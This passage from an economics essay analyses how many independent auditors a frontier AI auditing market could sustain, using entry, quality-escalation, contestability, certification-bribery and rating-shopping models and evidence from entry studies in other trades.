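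Each additional auditor requires a larger increase in spending than the one before. The second can cover its costs once spending (S) reaches 4F, the third at 9F and the fourth at 16F. If F is $60 million, those thresholds are $240 million, $540 million and $960 million. If F is $300 million, the second auditor can't cover its costs until spending reaches $1.2 billion, or twelve clients spending $100 million each.

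Profits can also persist after some entry because firms come in whole numbers. Ellison, an economist at MIT, makes this point in a lecture on entry, calling equilibrium profits a "rounding error". If F were $67 million, a third auditor would not quite cover its costs, and the existing two could keep making $83 million each. If F were $66 million, the third would enter and all three would make less than $1 million each. High profits at existing auditors are therefore weak evidence that another will enter.

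These calculations assume that each firm knows how many others will enter. Ellison notes that this is wrong for a procurement auction with a single deadline and sealed bids. Firms then have to guess, and sometimes too many enter and sometimes too few. The accord's hiring deadline of 31 December is somewhat similar. The model also assumes that firms have sunk their fixed costs before they compete. Vickers (1989), in *The Nature of Costs and the Number of Firms at Cournot Equilibrium*, finds that if they have not, a wide range of numbers of firms can be stable, so "three" is less exact than it appears.

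### How hard auditors compete on price

If clients see no difference between auditors, and any auditor could take on all the work, whoever charges slightly less wins every client. Under this kind of price competition, called Bertrand competition, two firms would push the fee down to c and have no margin left to pay their fixed costs. A second firm that expects this stays out, so the market has one auditor whether S is $600 million or $600 billion, provided that entry costs something.

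Duvall and Ford, writing about American telecommunications, point out that the prospect of very strong competition can leave a market with a lone seller by keeping others away, even though people usually take a lone seller as a sign of weak competition. A client that announced it would always choose the cheapest auditor could therefore end up with only one to choose from.

Professional custom or a regulator might instead keep fees steady. If every auditor keeps a margin of 50%, there is $300 million of operating profit to share. Five firms can each cover a fixed cost of $60 million, but a sixth would reduce everyone's share to $50 million. The same clients with the same costs can therefore support one auditor, three or five, depending on how the firms set their fees. Having five is not necessarily a better deal for clients, because the five firms charge twice the cost of the work, while the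 three Cournot firms charge one and a half times the cost.

Frontier auditing is probably closer to Cournot competition than to an all-out price war, because specialists are scarce. An auditor with thirty people cannot take on all six developers simply by bidding low. Duvall and Ford cite a relevant result by the economists Kreps and Scheinkman, which shows that if firms must choose their capacity before they compete on price, they reach the Cournot outcome. But they warn that the result is not reliable when firms have spare capacity. If automated testing let one team audit every developer, auditors could compete much harder on fees. Cheaper tools would then reduce both the cost of entry and what a newcomer could expect to earn.

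### Quality escalation

So far we have assumed that every auditor faces the same fixed cost and cannot change it. But an auditor can choose to spend more than the minimum on research, training or better test software to win clients. If its rivals do the same, the result is quality escalation, in which fixed spending keeps rising as the market grows, so the larger market does not support more firms.

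Sutton's model of this has three stages. Firms enter, then each chooses a level of quality, u, and then they compete as in the Cournot model, with clients buying wherever they get the most quality for their money. Duvall and Ford give the fixed cost he uses:

F(u) = κ + (α/γ)(u^γ − 1)

Here κ is the minimum cost of entry, which buys a quality of 1, and α scales the cost of raising quality above that. The important term is γ, which measures how steeply fixed cost rises with quality. When quality is already high, raising it by another 1% raises fixed cost by about γ%, so doubling quality roughly doubles the cost if γ is 1 and multiplies it by about sixteen if γ is 4.

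Imagine N auditors with the same quality, u, one of which considers moving to a different quality, v. Its operating profit would become

S × [1 − (N − 1)/(1 + (N − 1)v/u)]²

If v equals u, this is S/N² again. For a small improvement, calculus shows that 1% more quality raises the firm's operating profit by 2(N − 1)²/N per cent. The same improvement raises its fixed cost by γ per cent. Free entry has already brought operating profit down to the level of fixed cost, so both percentages apply to the same amount of money. The firm stops improving when they are equal:

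2(N − 1)²/N = γ

Multiplying this out gives 2N² − (4 + γ)N + 2 = 0. The solution with more than one firm is about 2.0 when γ is 1, 2.6 when γ is 2 and 3.7 when γ is 4. Rounded down to whole firms, that is two, two and three. S does not appear in the equation, so once the market is large enough, further growth adds no auditors. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) works from Sutton's equation for markets of any size, which reduces to the equation above when S is very large.

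Competition on quality limits the number of auditors. Suppose there are four and γ is 2. Any one of them could add 4.5% to its operating profit by spending 2% more on quality, so all four do. Because they all improve equally, none gains clients, and each still earns S/16 but has higher costs. They keep increasing their spending until one can no longer cover its costs and leaves.

If spending in the earlier example grew tenfold to $6 billion and the fixed cost stayed at $60 million, ten Cournot auditors could survive. With escalation and γ equal to 1, there would be only two, each with a fixed cost of about $1.5 billion. The number of auditors is lowest when quality is cheap to buy, because each firm then has the strongest reason to outspend the others.

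Market growth can even reduce the number of firms. In a simulation by Ford and Stern with γ equal to 2, the market has room for slightly more than three firms when they begin to invest in quality, and the number then falls towards 2.6 as the market grows. Fees rise a little as firms leave, but quality rises faster, so clients get more for each dollar than they did in the smaller market. Ford and Stern conclude that such high concentration may be good for buyers, but they do not count the value of having a second opinion.

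*Auditor Size and Audit Quality Revisited* (Sirois, Marmousez and Simunic, 2016) applies the model to audits of company accounts. They argue that the four largest accounting firms compete through what they call audit technology, which includes training, standardised procedures and advertising. For example, Deloitte planned to spend $300 million on a training centre in Texas. Smaller firms do not try to match this investment, and they survive by serving clients that will not pay for it. Sirois and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of American local markets, which found that auditing was more concentrated in larger markets, a pattern that is hard to explain if fixed costs are the same everywhere.

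Whether frontier AI auditing would develop like this depends partly on what clients want. Sirois and colleagues assume that companies want the best audit for their money, but acknowledge that this assumption fails if the managers who choose the auditor have different interests from the shareholders. An auditor that spent more on quality would not win business from a developer that only wanted to pass.

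The number of auditors also depends on whether better audits come from tools or from hours. Ellison explains the distinction, which comes from the economists Shaked and Sutton. If quality adds little to the cost of each audit once a firm has invested in it, every client wants the best auditor when fees are low, and only a few firms can survive. If better work takes many more hours for each client, some clients will prefer a cheaper audit, and many firms can survive at different levels of quality. Test software fits the first case. Placing six people inside a developer for months is closer to the second, because the auditor has to pay for six more people at the next client. Accenture's and Anthropic's planned investment could start an escalation in spending if most of it goes into tools.

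Sutton compared his predictions with twenty food and drink markets in six countries, and argues that some of the predictions hold under many different assumptions. But the exact limits of 2.0, 2.6 and 3.7 depend on one particular form of demand and cost. In *Sunk Cost and Market Structure*, a review of Sutton's book, Stewart agrees with him that such models are sensitive to their details. The more dependable prediction is that a bigger market need not have more auditors if auditors compete by spending on quality.

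### Few clients and few openings

These models assume that spending divides smoothly among auditors, as it might with thousands of customers, but it doesn't with only six clients. If fees hold at a 50% margin, six clients can support at most three auditors, rather than the five there seemed to be room for. One client brings an auditor $50 million of operating profit, which doesn't cover the fixed cost of $60 million, so each auditor needs at least two clients.

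The number of openings for auditors is the number of clients multiplied by the number of auditors each one uses. Six clients with one auditor each provide six openings, which a single firm could fill. If each client used four different auditors, there would be 24 openings, but each firm could fill at most six, so there would have to be at least four firms.

Adding openings does not necessarily increase total fees. If each client divides the same $100 million among four auditors, an opening brings in $25 million in fees and $12.5 million in operating profit. An auditor then needs five openings to cover its costs, so twenty-four openings support four firms. If each client instead pays $100 million to each of its four auditors, an auditor needs only two openings, and the same twenty-four support twelve firms. A rule requiring several auditors for every developer would set a minimum number of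 firms, but it would not ensure that any of them could cover their costs.

Current recommendations do little to create openings for more auditors. Brundage and colleagues want all frontier developers to meet the lowest assurance level and the most advanced developers to reach the next level soon, but one auditor per client can be enough for both levels. OpenAI already has more than that, with four assessors.

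A newcomer also needs contracts to open up when it can compete for them. Suppose each of the six clients signs for three years and two contracts expire every year. A newcomer that wins one of them has $50 million to cover $60 million of fixed cost, so it makes a loss until it wins another the following year. If it wins neither, it loses $60 million. The established auditor can more easily afford to lose a contract because it has other clients.

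### What helps a newcomer and what hinders it

Clients can change this result by paying for a rival themselves. In the market with a fixed cost of $300 million, a second auditor would cut fees from four times c to twice c. Clients would gain about $416 million a year from that cut, or $69 million each, using the standard measure of the area under the demand curve between the two prices. Each auditor would lose $150 million, so clients would have to pay $300 million in total, or $50 million each, to keep both in business. All six clients would therefore gain more than they paid.

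The clients might still fail to fund a second auditor, because a client that refuses to pay enjoys the lower fees anyway. If one refuses, the other five can pay $60 million each and still gain. If two refuse, the remaining four would have to pay $75 million each, which is more than the second auditor is worth to them. A joint fund with binding contributions would solve this, but competitors would have to agree on its budget and on which auditor to support.

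Advance contracts are a simpler way for clients to bring in a rival. If the fixed cost is $60 million and the margin is 50%, a newcomer is guaranteed to cover its costs when two clients promise it their work before it spends anything. Long contracts can therefore protect an established auditor from rivals or a newcomer from the risk of entering, depending on which one signs the clients first. A developer might make such a promise simply to have a second supplier.

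In the example, adding a second auditor leaves society $34 million a year worse off. Clients gain $416 million, but the first auditor's result falls by $300 million, from a $150 million profit to a $150 million loss, and the second auditor also loses $150 million. At that fixed cost, lower fees alone would not justify a second auditor. The case for subsidising one depends on whether it would also catch mistakes or bring better methods, and whether those benefits would be worth more than $34 million a year.

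Ellison shows that when firms sell the same thing, too many often enter without outside help, because a newcomer counts all the business it wins as a gain, even though it takes most of it from others. In a simple model where customers differ in taste and choose the seller nearest their taste, exactly twice as many firms enter as would be best. Polo adds that when firms offer different things, either too many or too few can enter. Auditors with different methods offer different things, so economic theory alone cannot settle whether three would be too many.

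Donors can support a newcomer without any agreement among clients. An auditor whose donors pay its fixed cost needs to charge only c. If clients thought the two interchangeable, it could drive out an established commercial auditor, which could not cover its own fixed cost at that fee. Clients would still have only one auditor, and it would depend on its donors. METR and Transluce may not have this effect now, since their work differs from Accenture's. Governments could also pay. Bova and colleagues think governments may need to encourage a range of possible auditors to invest in new tools.

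Specialisation lowers the cost of entry but also shrinks the market. If the $600 million and the fixed cost both divide equally among four types of risk, each specialty is worth $150 million and a specialist's fixed cost is $15 million. The ratio of S to F is still ten, so three Cournot firms can survive in each specialty. But some costs hardly shrink with the scope of the work. A biology specialist needs secure premises, lawyers and approval from the developer, as a general auditor does. If these bring a specialist's fixed cost to $40 million, each specialty has room for only one firm.

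Firms in related trades may have already paid for much of what an auditor needs. Suppose a consulting firm would have to spend only an extra $100 million a year to become an auditor, while the established auditor has fixed costs of $300 million a year. The consulting firm can expect $150 million of operating profit as one of two auditors, so it enters. The established auditor also earns $150 million, which covers only half of its fixed costs, so it may eventually have to leave. Entry from a related trade can therefore lead to a period of competition and then a different sole auditor.

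Switching costs have the opposite effect. A developer that changes auditors has to vet new people, explain its systems again and perhaps rebuild the connections for the auditor's tools. If that costs $20 million, a newcomer must offer a discount of about that size to win each client. Its first-year operating profit from two clients would then be $60 million instead of $100 million, just enough to cover its fixed cost. The newcomer may expect to recover the discounts later, when switching costs discourage its own clients from leaving, but it needs investors willing to wait.

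If developers admit only firms they already know, the number of auditors cannot exceed the number of approved firms, however much clients spend. A newcomer with better security may be able to reassure a developer that refuses access to protect its secrets, but it can do little if the developer prefers a familiar auditor.

### When the threat of a rival is enough

A sole auditor might behave well if it knew that a rival could enter at any moment. Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, specifies when this would happen. A market is contestable if a newcomer can match the established firm's quality and cost, and can leave without losing what it spent to enter. The newcomer can then make what Baumol calls a hit-and-run entry, in which it charges slightly less than the established firm, takes the business, and leaves with the profit before that firm has changed its price.

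Even a sole firm in a contestable market cannot keep an abnormal profit. In the example with a fixed cost of $300 million, a sole auditor that charged four times c would attract a rival that could enter, undercut it and leave. It is safe only if it lowers its fee to twice c, where its operating profit just equals its fixed cost. Two Cournot auditors would charge the same fee, but their fixed costs would total $600 million. If frontier auditing were really contestable, clients could get the fees of a two-auditor market with only one auditor's fixed costs.

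Sunk costs quickly weaken the threat of entry. Suppose a newcomer has to spend $1.5 billion on a team, tools and premises that will last five years. If it leaves after one year, its assets are still worth $1.2 billion. If it can sell or reuse all of them at that value, the year has cost it $300 million and entering can be profitable. But if it would lose an eighth of that value, or $150 million, the year costs $450 million, which is all the operating profit it would earn even at the capped fee. If a newcomer expects to lose more than $150 million when it leaves, the established auditor can charge the full four times c and ignore the threat.

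An AI auditor would probably lose more than an eighth, because it could not resell the time it spent winning a developer's approval or the tests it built for that developer's systems. A large consulting firm would lose less, since it could move its staff back to other clients. The most credible threat to a sole auditor may therefore come from firms that do very little AI auditing now.

Hit-and-run entry, as Baumol describes it, also requires the newcomer to earn its profit before the established firm changes its price. In auditing, the established firm is more likely to act first, because a sole auditor could cut its fee within a day, while a rival might need months to pass a security review. A client could protect the newcomer by signing a contract with it beforehand, as long as the client then turned down the sole auditor's cheaper offer.

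Polo describes how the idea inspired the deregulation of American airlines in the late 1970s, which put it to a real test. Airlines could lease aircraft and move them between routes, and airports supplied the ground services, so little of an airline's investment seemed to be sunk in any single route. But the established carriers kept the best take-off and landing slots and built up dominant positions at their hub airports. After some turbulent years, they kept rivals out of their main hubs while still making a profit. An AI developer's permission to work inside the company could have the same effect as a slot, because a rival auditor can do nothing without that permission, even with excellent staff and equipment.

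Baumol said that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable, and offered perfect contestability mainly as a standard for judging them. The idea has another weakness when applied to auditing, because it assumes clients can tell whether a newcomer's work is as good as an established auditor's. Clients can compare fees immediately, but they may not discover for years that an auditor has missed something.

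Sunk costs can also keep firms in a market once they have entered. A firm that cannot recover its investment may keep operating as long as its income covers its running costs. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* examines 31 chemical products and finds more producers where sunk costs were higher relative to variable costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. This is more consistent with firms being slow to leave than with rivals being deterred from entering. The effect is probably weaker in auditing, because an auditor's specialists can resign at short notice, whereas chemical plants last for decades. Still, a second auditor set up with help from clients or donors might survive for some time after that help ended if its fees covered salaries.

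## Economic models of trust in auditors

An auditor's report is useful only if outsiders believe it, so the auditor needs a reason to stay honest when its client would prefer a better result. Economists who model entry usually leave this problem out by assuming that everyone trusts every firm equally. Other economists have studied it as certification, in which a third party inspects something that buyers cannot judge for themselves. Some of them conclude that trust favours a single firm, but that conclusion depends on who reads the reports and what happens to an auditor that misleads those readers.

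### When refusing a bribe pays

Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, works out when a certifier will turn down a bribe. In his model, a new producer arrives in each period with one item to sell, worth anything from 0 to 1. Only the producer knows its value. For a fee, a certifier will inspect the item and announce what it is worth. The certifier could instead take a bribe, skip the inspection and announce the top value. Buyers discover the truth once they have used the item, and they never trust that certifier again. The certifier therefore stays honest if

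[δ/(1 − δ)] × (1 − 2p)(p − c) ≥ λ(1 − p)

The left side is the future profit the certifier expects from staying honest. The certifier charges a fee of p and each inspection costs it c, so it makes p − c on each job. A fraction 1 − 2p of producers find the fee worth paying. The discount factor, δ, is what a dollar of next period's profit is worth today, and multiplying one period's profit by δ/(1 − δ) gives today's value of the profits from all future periods.

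The right side is the bribe. Buyers will pay p for an uncertified item because p is the average value of items whose producers don't pay for certification. A false top rating raises the price to 1, so the producer of a worthless item would pay up to 1 − p for that rating. The bribe may take an awkward form, such as extra consulting work, and λ is the fraction of its value that the certifier gets.

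For example, suppose that items are worth up to $100, inspections are free, bribes come in cash and δ is 0.95. At a fee of $10, 80% of producers buy certification, so a sole certifier earns $8 a period on average. Its future earnings are worth 19 times that, or $152, so it refuses the largest possible bribe of $90. If two certifiers share the producers equally, each has only $76 to lose, so it takes the bribe.

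The two certifiers could stay honest by charging more. In this example, the lowest fee at which bribes fail is about $5.60 for one certifier, $12.20 for each of two and $22 for each of three. With four certifiers, no fee keeps them all honest, because a higher fee also drives customers away. Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly, even though the cost per inspection is the same at any volume. Certifiers that compete on price undercut one another until the fee is so low that buyers will believe only a firm that has the whole market.

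The price-cutting matters as much as the bribery. A sole certifier free to set its own fee would charge $25, and at that fee three certifiers could all resist bribes. If scarce staff or professional custom kept audit fees high, more than one firm could be trusted. Strausz also finds that a certifier may need to charge more than the usual monopoly fee to be believed, but with free inspections and cash bribes this happens only when δ is between about 0.854 and 0.857.

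The same reasoning explains why producers hire an outsider. If six producers took turns to sell, buyers could believe each one's own statements only if δ were at least 0.935. They could believe a certifier that worked for all six if δ were at least 0.854, because the certifier would lose all six producers' business by lying for one of them. An AI developer that reports on its own safety is like the lone producer, since it risks only its own business by lying.

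Free entry weakens auditors' incentive to be honest, because firms keep entering until there is little profit left to protect. In the invented market where developers spend $600 million a year and each auditor has a fixed cost of $60 million, a sole auditor makes a profit of $390 million a year, while each of three makes about $7 million. If δ is 0.9, future profits are worth nine times one year's, or about $3.5 billion for the sole auditor and $60 million for each of the three. A side contract worth $100 million could therefore tempt any of the three. Sunk costs deter entry, but they also strengthen the incentive to be honest. If an auditor could not recover its fixed costs, losing its clients would cost it $67 million a year, worth $600 million in total, and it would refuse the contract.

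Two of Strausz's assumptions fit frontier AI badly. The first is that a certifier can take only one bribe before buyers find out. An AI auditor might work for six developers at once and be lenient to all of them before anything goes wrong. Both the gain and the loss from dishonesty would then grow with the number of clients, and a sole auditor would be no more trustworthy than a small one. The second assumption is that buyers always discover a lie, but a dangerous flaw in an AI system might stay hidden for years or never cause harm. If outsiders exposed only one false report in ten, the sole auditor's expected loss would fall from $3.5 billion to $350 million.

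### One client among many

The best-known argument for large auditors in accounting comes from *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981). An auditor that already knows a client's business can earn more from that client than a newcomer could, so the client can put pressure on the auditor by threatening to leave. If the auditor gives in, it keeps that client but risks its income from all the others. An auditor with more clients is therefore less vulnerable to pressure from any one of them.

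Suppose an auditor has n equally valuable clients, and one will leave unless it gets a lenient report. If the auditor refuses, it keeps n − 1 clients. If it agrees, it keeps all n unless outsiders find out, in which case it loses them all. The auditor therefore keeps more clients on average by refusing if the chance of discovery is more than 1/n. An auditor of all six signatories of the White House accord would stay honest if that chance were above about 17%. For an auditor with three clients, the threshold would be about 33%.

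The threshold is the client's share of the auditor's income. The traditional warning level of 10% or 15% of fees, which Brundage and colleagues mention, would therefore be enough only if outsiders discovered at least that proportion of lenient reports. Having six clients helps less if one of them pays half the fees, because the threshold for that client is then one half rather than the one sixth it would be if all six paid equally.

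Income from other work can make an auditor stricter or more lenient. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 made American companies buy their audits and much of their consulting from different firms. Strausz points out that this may have made auditors easier to corrupt, because an auditor with less future income has less to lose. But a company can also use consulting work to bribe its auditor. The accounting firm Andersen allegedly got lucrative extra work in return for approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. A scandal could damage Accenture's large consulting business, which gives it a reason to be strict with Anthropic, but part of that business depends on Claude, so it also has a reason to be lenient.

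Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, but having many other clients did not save it. DeAngelo's argument treats the firm as one decision-maker, but a partner whose pay and promotion depend mainly on one client may take a risk that would be foolish for the firm.

### How much a sole auditor reveals

An honest auditor may still reveal very little to the public. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, finds that in many settings a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard, and that it can keep a large share of the gains from trade even so.

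Strausz's $100 items show why a vague certificate can be profitable. Suppose the certifier approves every item, and buyers assume that anything without its approval is worthless. Approved items then sell for their average value of $50. Since an unapproved item sells for nothing, every producer will pay up to $50 for approval, and the certifier can charge almost that much. If it published exact values instead, its best fee would be $25 and only half the producers would pay, so it would earn an average of $12.50 per item, about a quarter of what it earns by approving everything.

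In Lizzeri's model, competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. The producer of a $90 item gains nothing from a vague certificate that makes it look like a $50 one, so a rival certifier can win that producer's business by offering an exact report. Once the best items are gone, the average value of items with the vague certificate falls, giving producers of the next-best items a reason to switch too. Jin, Kato and List, in *That's News to Me*, looked for a similar pattern in sports card grading, where the first grader had a monopoly before others entered.

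Lizzeri's model suggests that a sole auditor of frontier AI might issue only a bare statement that a developer's controls are adequate. A rival that published detailed findings could attract the developers with the best controls, because their customers could then see the difference. But the model assumes that certifiers always report what they have promised to, which leaves out bribery. Strausz's model includes bribery but assumes that an honest certifier reveals everything it knows, which leaves out vague reports. Neither model can therefore settle whether a single auditor would inform the public better than several.

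### Auditor shopping

Several auditors can mislead the public even if none of them lies. Suppose each auditor judges correctly 80% of the time, their mistakes are unrelated, and a developer with an unsafe model publishes only favourable reports. With one auditor, the developer has a 20% chance of a favourable report. If two auditors each write a report, the chance of at least one favourable report rises to 36%, and with four auditors it rises to 59%.

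*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) builds this behaviour into a model of credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a bond is to default. The company selling the bond sees each proposed rating and pays only for those it chooses to publish. Sophisticated investors notice when a rating is missing, while trusting investors believe whatever they see. In AI auditing, suppose half of all AI models are safe. A trusting reader who sees one favourable report thinks the AI model is 80% likely to be safe. A sophisticated reader who knows that the developer consulted two auditors infers that the missing report was bad, and puts the chance at 50%.

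Agencies in this model can also lie. An agency inflates a rating when its fee is larger than the expected loss from damage to its reputation, which is the chance that the bond defaults multiplied by the agency's future profits. If the fee were $5 million, the chance of default 10% and the future profits $40 million, the expected loss would be $4 million and the agency would inflate the rating. An agency has even more reason to inflate ratings for a client that brings more business or keeps coming back.

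Bolton and colleagues then compare one agency with two. When all the agencies are truthful, investors as a whole do better with one, because a second gives the seller another chance to find a flattering rating. When all of them inflate, one and two are equally bad, and investors would do better with no ratings. But two truthful agencies are better than one that inflates. A sole agency has more to gain by inflating, since the first good rating is worth more to a seller than the second, but it probably also has more future business to lose. In a version with two periods, these effects cancel out, and one agency is truthful under the same conditions as two, so having one is always better.

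These results require enough trusting investors, because hiding a bad rating would achieve nothing if every investor were sophisticated. Sellers must also be able to see ratings before choosing which to buy. Weak penalties are needed only for the result that agencies inflate ratings. If agencies expected to lose more than their fees by inflating, they would stay truthful, but sellers could still hide bad ratings, so one agency would still be better than two. Bolton and colleagues show that if a law made every seller buy and publish a rating from both agencies, two would be better than one and investors would get all the information the agencies had.

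They recommend that clients pay before the work starts, so that an agency's fee doesn't depend on giving a good rating, and that agencies publish every rating a client has requested. But an agency paid in advance may not work hard, so they also want a regulator to check its methods. A client could still get around the disclosure rule by asking informally what the result would be before requesting a rating.

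OpenAI named its four assessors before most of them had started, so outsiders will notice if one never reports. If a developer instead tried several auditors privately and announced only its favourite, outsiders would not know that any reports were missing. Insurers and governments can probably ask how many auditors a developer approached, but an ordinary customer who sees "externally audited" is much more like the trusting investor. The pressure to shop for auditors will therefore depend partly on which of these groups developers most want to convince.

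### Paying for detection or for deterrence

A government could try to keep auditors strict by changing how they earn money. Bova and colleagues compare two ways of doing this in a simulation with 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor decides whether to be thorough, which costs it 1 unit more than being superficial. A thorough auditor has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a superficial one has no chance. The companies are racing to build a valuable system, and skipping safety work makes them faster. Each company sees how good its auditor is before deciding how safe to be.

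The government cannot tell good auditors from bad ones. Under "adversarial incentives", it pays an auditor 1.2 units for catching an unsafe company. Under "vigilant incentives", it pays every auditor 1.2 units but takes the money back if it learns that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. The table gives the auditor's average earnings in each case, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| How companies behave | Thorough, paid to catch | Superficial, paid to catch | Thorough, paid to deter | Superficial, paid to deter |
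|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Payment for catching companies fails in every row, because a superficial auditor always earns more. A larger bounty would not help in the last row, where companies behave well as soon as they see a thorough auditor, so that auditor catches no one and earns no bounty. Payment for deterrence works in that row if it exceeds the extra cost of being thorough. It fails when companies are always safe, because a superficial auditor then collects 1.2 units without deterring anyone. In the simulation, some auditors therefore become complacent, some companies become unsafe again, and only some auditors are thorough at any one time.

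Vigilant incentives resemble the suggestion on LessWrong that evaluators should owe a large sum for any fault they miss. Both have the problem that somebody else must discover the fault. The researchers accept that the government would have to monitor AI companies itself. If it could do that well, it might need private auditors less, but the researchers find that a government doing all the checking would also slow down companies whose work carried little risk.

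The simulation provides little evidence about how many auditors there would be. It fixes the number in advance and assigns auditors to companies, so auditors don't decide whether to enter the market and companies can't choose a lenient one. Cutting the number of auditors from 50 to about 10 didn't change the results, but paying auditors had less benefit when there were only about 10 AI companies. It may therefore help less in a market with only six large clients.

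In *Both eyes open*, an earlier version of the work, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) discuss factors the simulation omits. They expect companies to pay more to auditors who seem likely to judge them favourably. They also worry that firms will stay out of auditing if one missed fault could ruin them, and that large auditors will buy up small ones. A payment scheme that kept auditors strict could therefore also reduce their number, unless the government paid newcomers to enter, as the researchers suggest it might.

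### Why lenient competitors can survive

Even if competition makes auditors lenient, it can last, because leniency ends competition only if people stop relying on the lenient firm's reports. In the credit rating model, two agencies that both inflate their ratings can stay in business together until a default exposes one of them and investors start ignoring its ratings. Neither gains by becoming honest before then, because its fees for inflated ratings are worth more than the future profits it expects to lose. In Strausz's model, buyers foresee which certifiers would take bribes and ignore those certifiers, so competition ends with one firm.

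Even then, the lenient firm might keep enough clients to survive. In the market with a fixed cost of $60 million and steady margins of 50%, an auditor needs at least two of the six clients. Suppose insurers accept reports only from auditor A. If four developers need insurance and the other two only want to say that someone has audited them, auditor B can keep those two and survive. If five need insurance, B is left with one client and has to close, and the insurers will have created a monopoly without intending to.

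A regulator can do the same thing faster. If the law requires an audit and the regulator stops recognising all but one firm, the others lose all their compulsory work at once. If it removes one lenient firm from a list of four, three remain and a newcomer may apply for the empty place. A scandal might also make readers distrust auditors in general, leaving no market for even one.

If readers of audit reports cannot tell strict auditors from lenient ones, developers that want an easy pass leave the strict firms, which have higher costs and cannot prove that their reports are better. The strict firms close first, and several lenient ones may remain until something goes visibly wrong.

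## Statistical studies and field experiments on competing auditors

Frontier AI auditing is too new to have its own statistics, so the best measurements come from other trades. Some studies cover auditors of company accounts, cars or factories. The best-known study of how many firms a small market can support covers dentists, plumbers and tyre dealers in the rural American West.

### How large a market a second firm needs

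Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, counted the doctors, dentists, pharmacists, plumbers and tyre dealers in 202 isolated towns. The average town had 3,740 people and was at least 20 miles from the next sizeable town, so most residents had to buy locally. Economists can rarely see what small firms earn, so Bresnahan and Reiss assumed that if a town has two dentists and not three, two can make a living there and three cannot. Comparing towns of different sizes gives the entry threshold, the market size at which one more firm can cover its costs.

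A lone pharmacist or tyre dealer needed a town of about 500 people, and a lone doctor or dentist needed 700 to 900. How the number of people needed per firm changes as firms are added matters more. If one dentist needs 800 people and two need 3,200, each of the two needs 1,600, twice as many as the lone dentist, probably because competition has reduced the profit on each patient. The table gives this ratio for each added firm, based on estimates that use a simplified measure of town size. A ratio of 1 means that each firm needs no more people than before.

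| Trade | Second firm | Third firm | Fourth firm | Fifth firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 2.33 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Dentists | 1.78 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Pharmacists | 2.08 | 1.58 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| Plumbers | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| Tyre dealers | 2.10 | 1.24 | 1.03 | 1.06 |

The second firm was by far the hardest to support, except among plumbers. Ellison interprets the results as showing that profit per customer falls by 40% to 50% when a second firm enters. By the fourth firm, the market mostly had to grow only in proportion to the number of firms.

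The Cournot model used earlier for AI auditors predicts ratios of 1.5 for the third firm, 1.33 for the fourth and 1.25 for the fifth. If auditing resembled rural medicine, the model would overstate the spending needed to support later entrants. In the invented market with $600 million of spending and fixed costs of $60 million, the model predicts three auditors. If the second still needs $240 million of spending but later ones follow the doctors' ratios, the third needs about $400 million and the fourth about $533 million, so the market can support four.

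A high ratio might also mean that the second firm has higher costs than the first, so Bresnahan and Reiss looked for evidence in prices. In the winter of 1990 an interviewer phoned 165 tyre dealers and asked for quotes on one common size of tyre. Adjusted for brand, durability and local wages, prices were about 8% lower in towns with five dealers than in towns with one. In the San Francisco Bay Area they were another 20% lower.

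Bresnahan and Reiss take these prices as support for their main finding, that most of the increase in competition comes with the second and third firms, but the prices fit that finding only loosely. Tyre dealers have one of the highest ratios for the second firm, yet tyres were no cheaper in towns with two dealers than in towns with one, and prices fell only with the third. Perhaps the second dealer had higher costs, or competed on something other than price. The Bay Area prices also suggest that a market with five firms can still be far from fully competitive. A developer that wanted a second auditor mainly to lower fees might be disappointed.

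*Market Size and Competition* (Grant, Kesternich and colleagues, 2019) identifies another problem with using these ratios to measure competition. In a textbook Cournot market with a straight-line demand curve, the ratio is 1.125 for the second firm, rises to 1.185 for the third and then declines, even though the second firm cuts the profit margin most. The paper therefore advises using changes in the ratio to judge changes in competition only from the third firm onwards. This problem matters less for the number of auditors, because a ratio of 2 means the second firm needed a much bigger market, whatever the reason.

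A market of a given size can support more firms if they offer different things. Schaumans and Verboven (2011), in *Entry and Competition in Differentiated Products Markets*, studied seven local services in Belgium, including architects, florists and restaurants. Using revenue data, they found that a second firm's entry cut markups by at least 30% in most of the trades, while later entrants had little further effect. The drop in markups did not show in the entry threshold ratios, which were close to 1 because new firms often brought in extra customers, making up for lower margins. Among bakeries, even a second firm made no difference to markups, and the Belgian competition authority had recently investigated bakeries over price-fixing.

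American car dealers show the reverse. Bresnahan and Reiss found that a town's market had to grow by an unusually large amount before a fourth dealer opened, and that this dealer was typically the second to sell General Motors cars. A second auditor of biological risk might likewise need more new business than the first auditor of cyber risk, since it would face a direct rival. *Entry in Monopoly Markets* (Bresnahan and Reiss, 1990) concludes that lone car dealers did not block a second from opening, so a sole seller is not always keeping others out.

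The ratio also depends on how isolated the towns are. When Bresnahan and Reiss repeated the analysis for small counties with other towns nearby, the ratio for the second dentist was only 1.13, against 1.82 in the most isolated towns. Patients could already drive to a dentist elsewhere, so a lone dentist had less monopoly power to lose. Consulting and accounting firms may similarly limit a lone AI auditor's monopoly power, but only if developers would give them access.

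All these studies observe markets at one point in time and assume that they have settled. Carree and Dejardin (2004), in *Entry thresholds and actual entry and exit in local markets*, instead followed 455 small Belgian municipalities for three years. They predicted how many firms each municipality could support in 13 trades, and then counted openings and closures. In all 13 trades, firms entered where there was room, but slowly. For each firm that a municipality was short of, between 0.03 and 0.18 extra firms opened in three years. Overcrowded municipalities did not lose firms faster than others. Profitable gaps can evidently stay open for a long time even in trades that need no security clearance, such as flower shops and catering.

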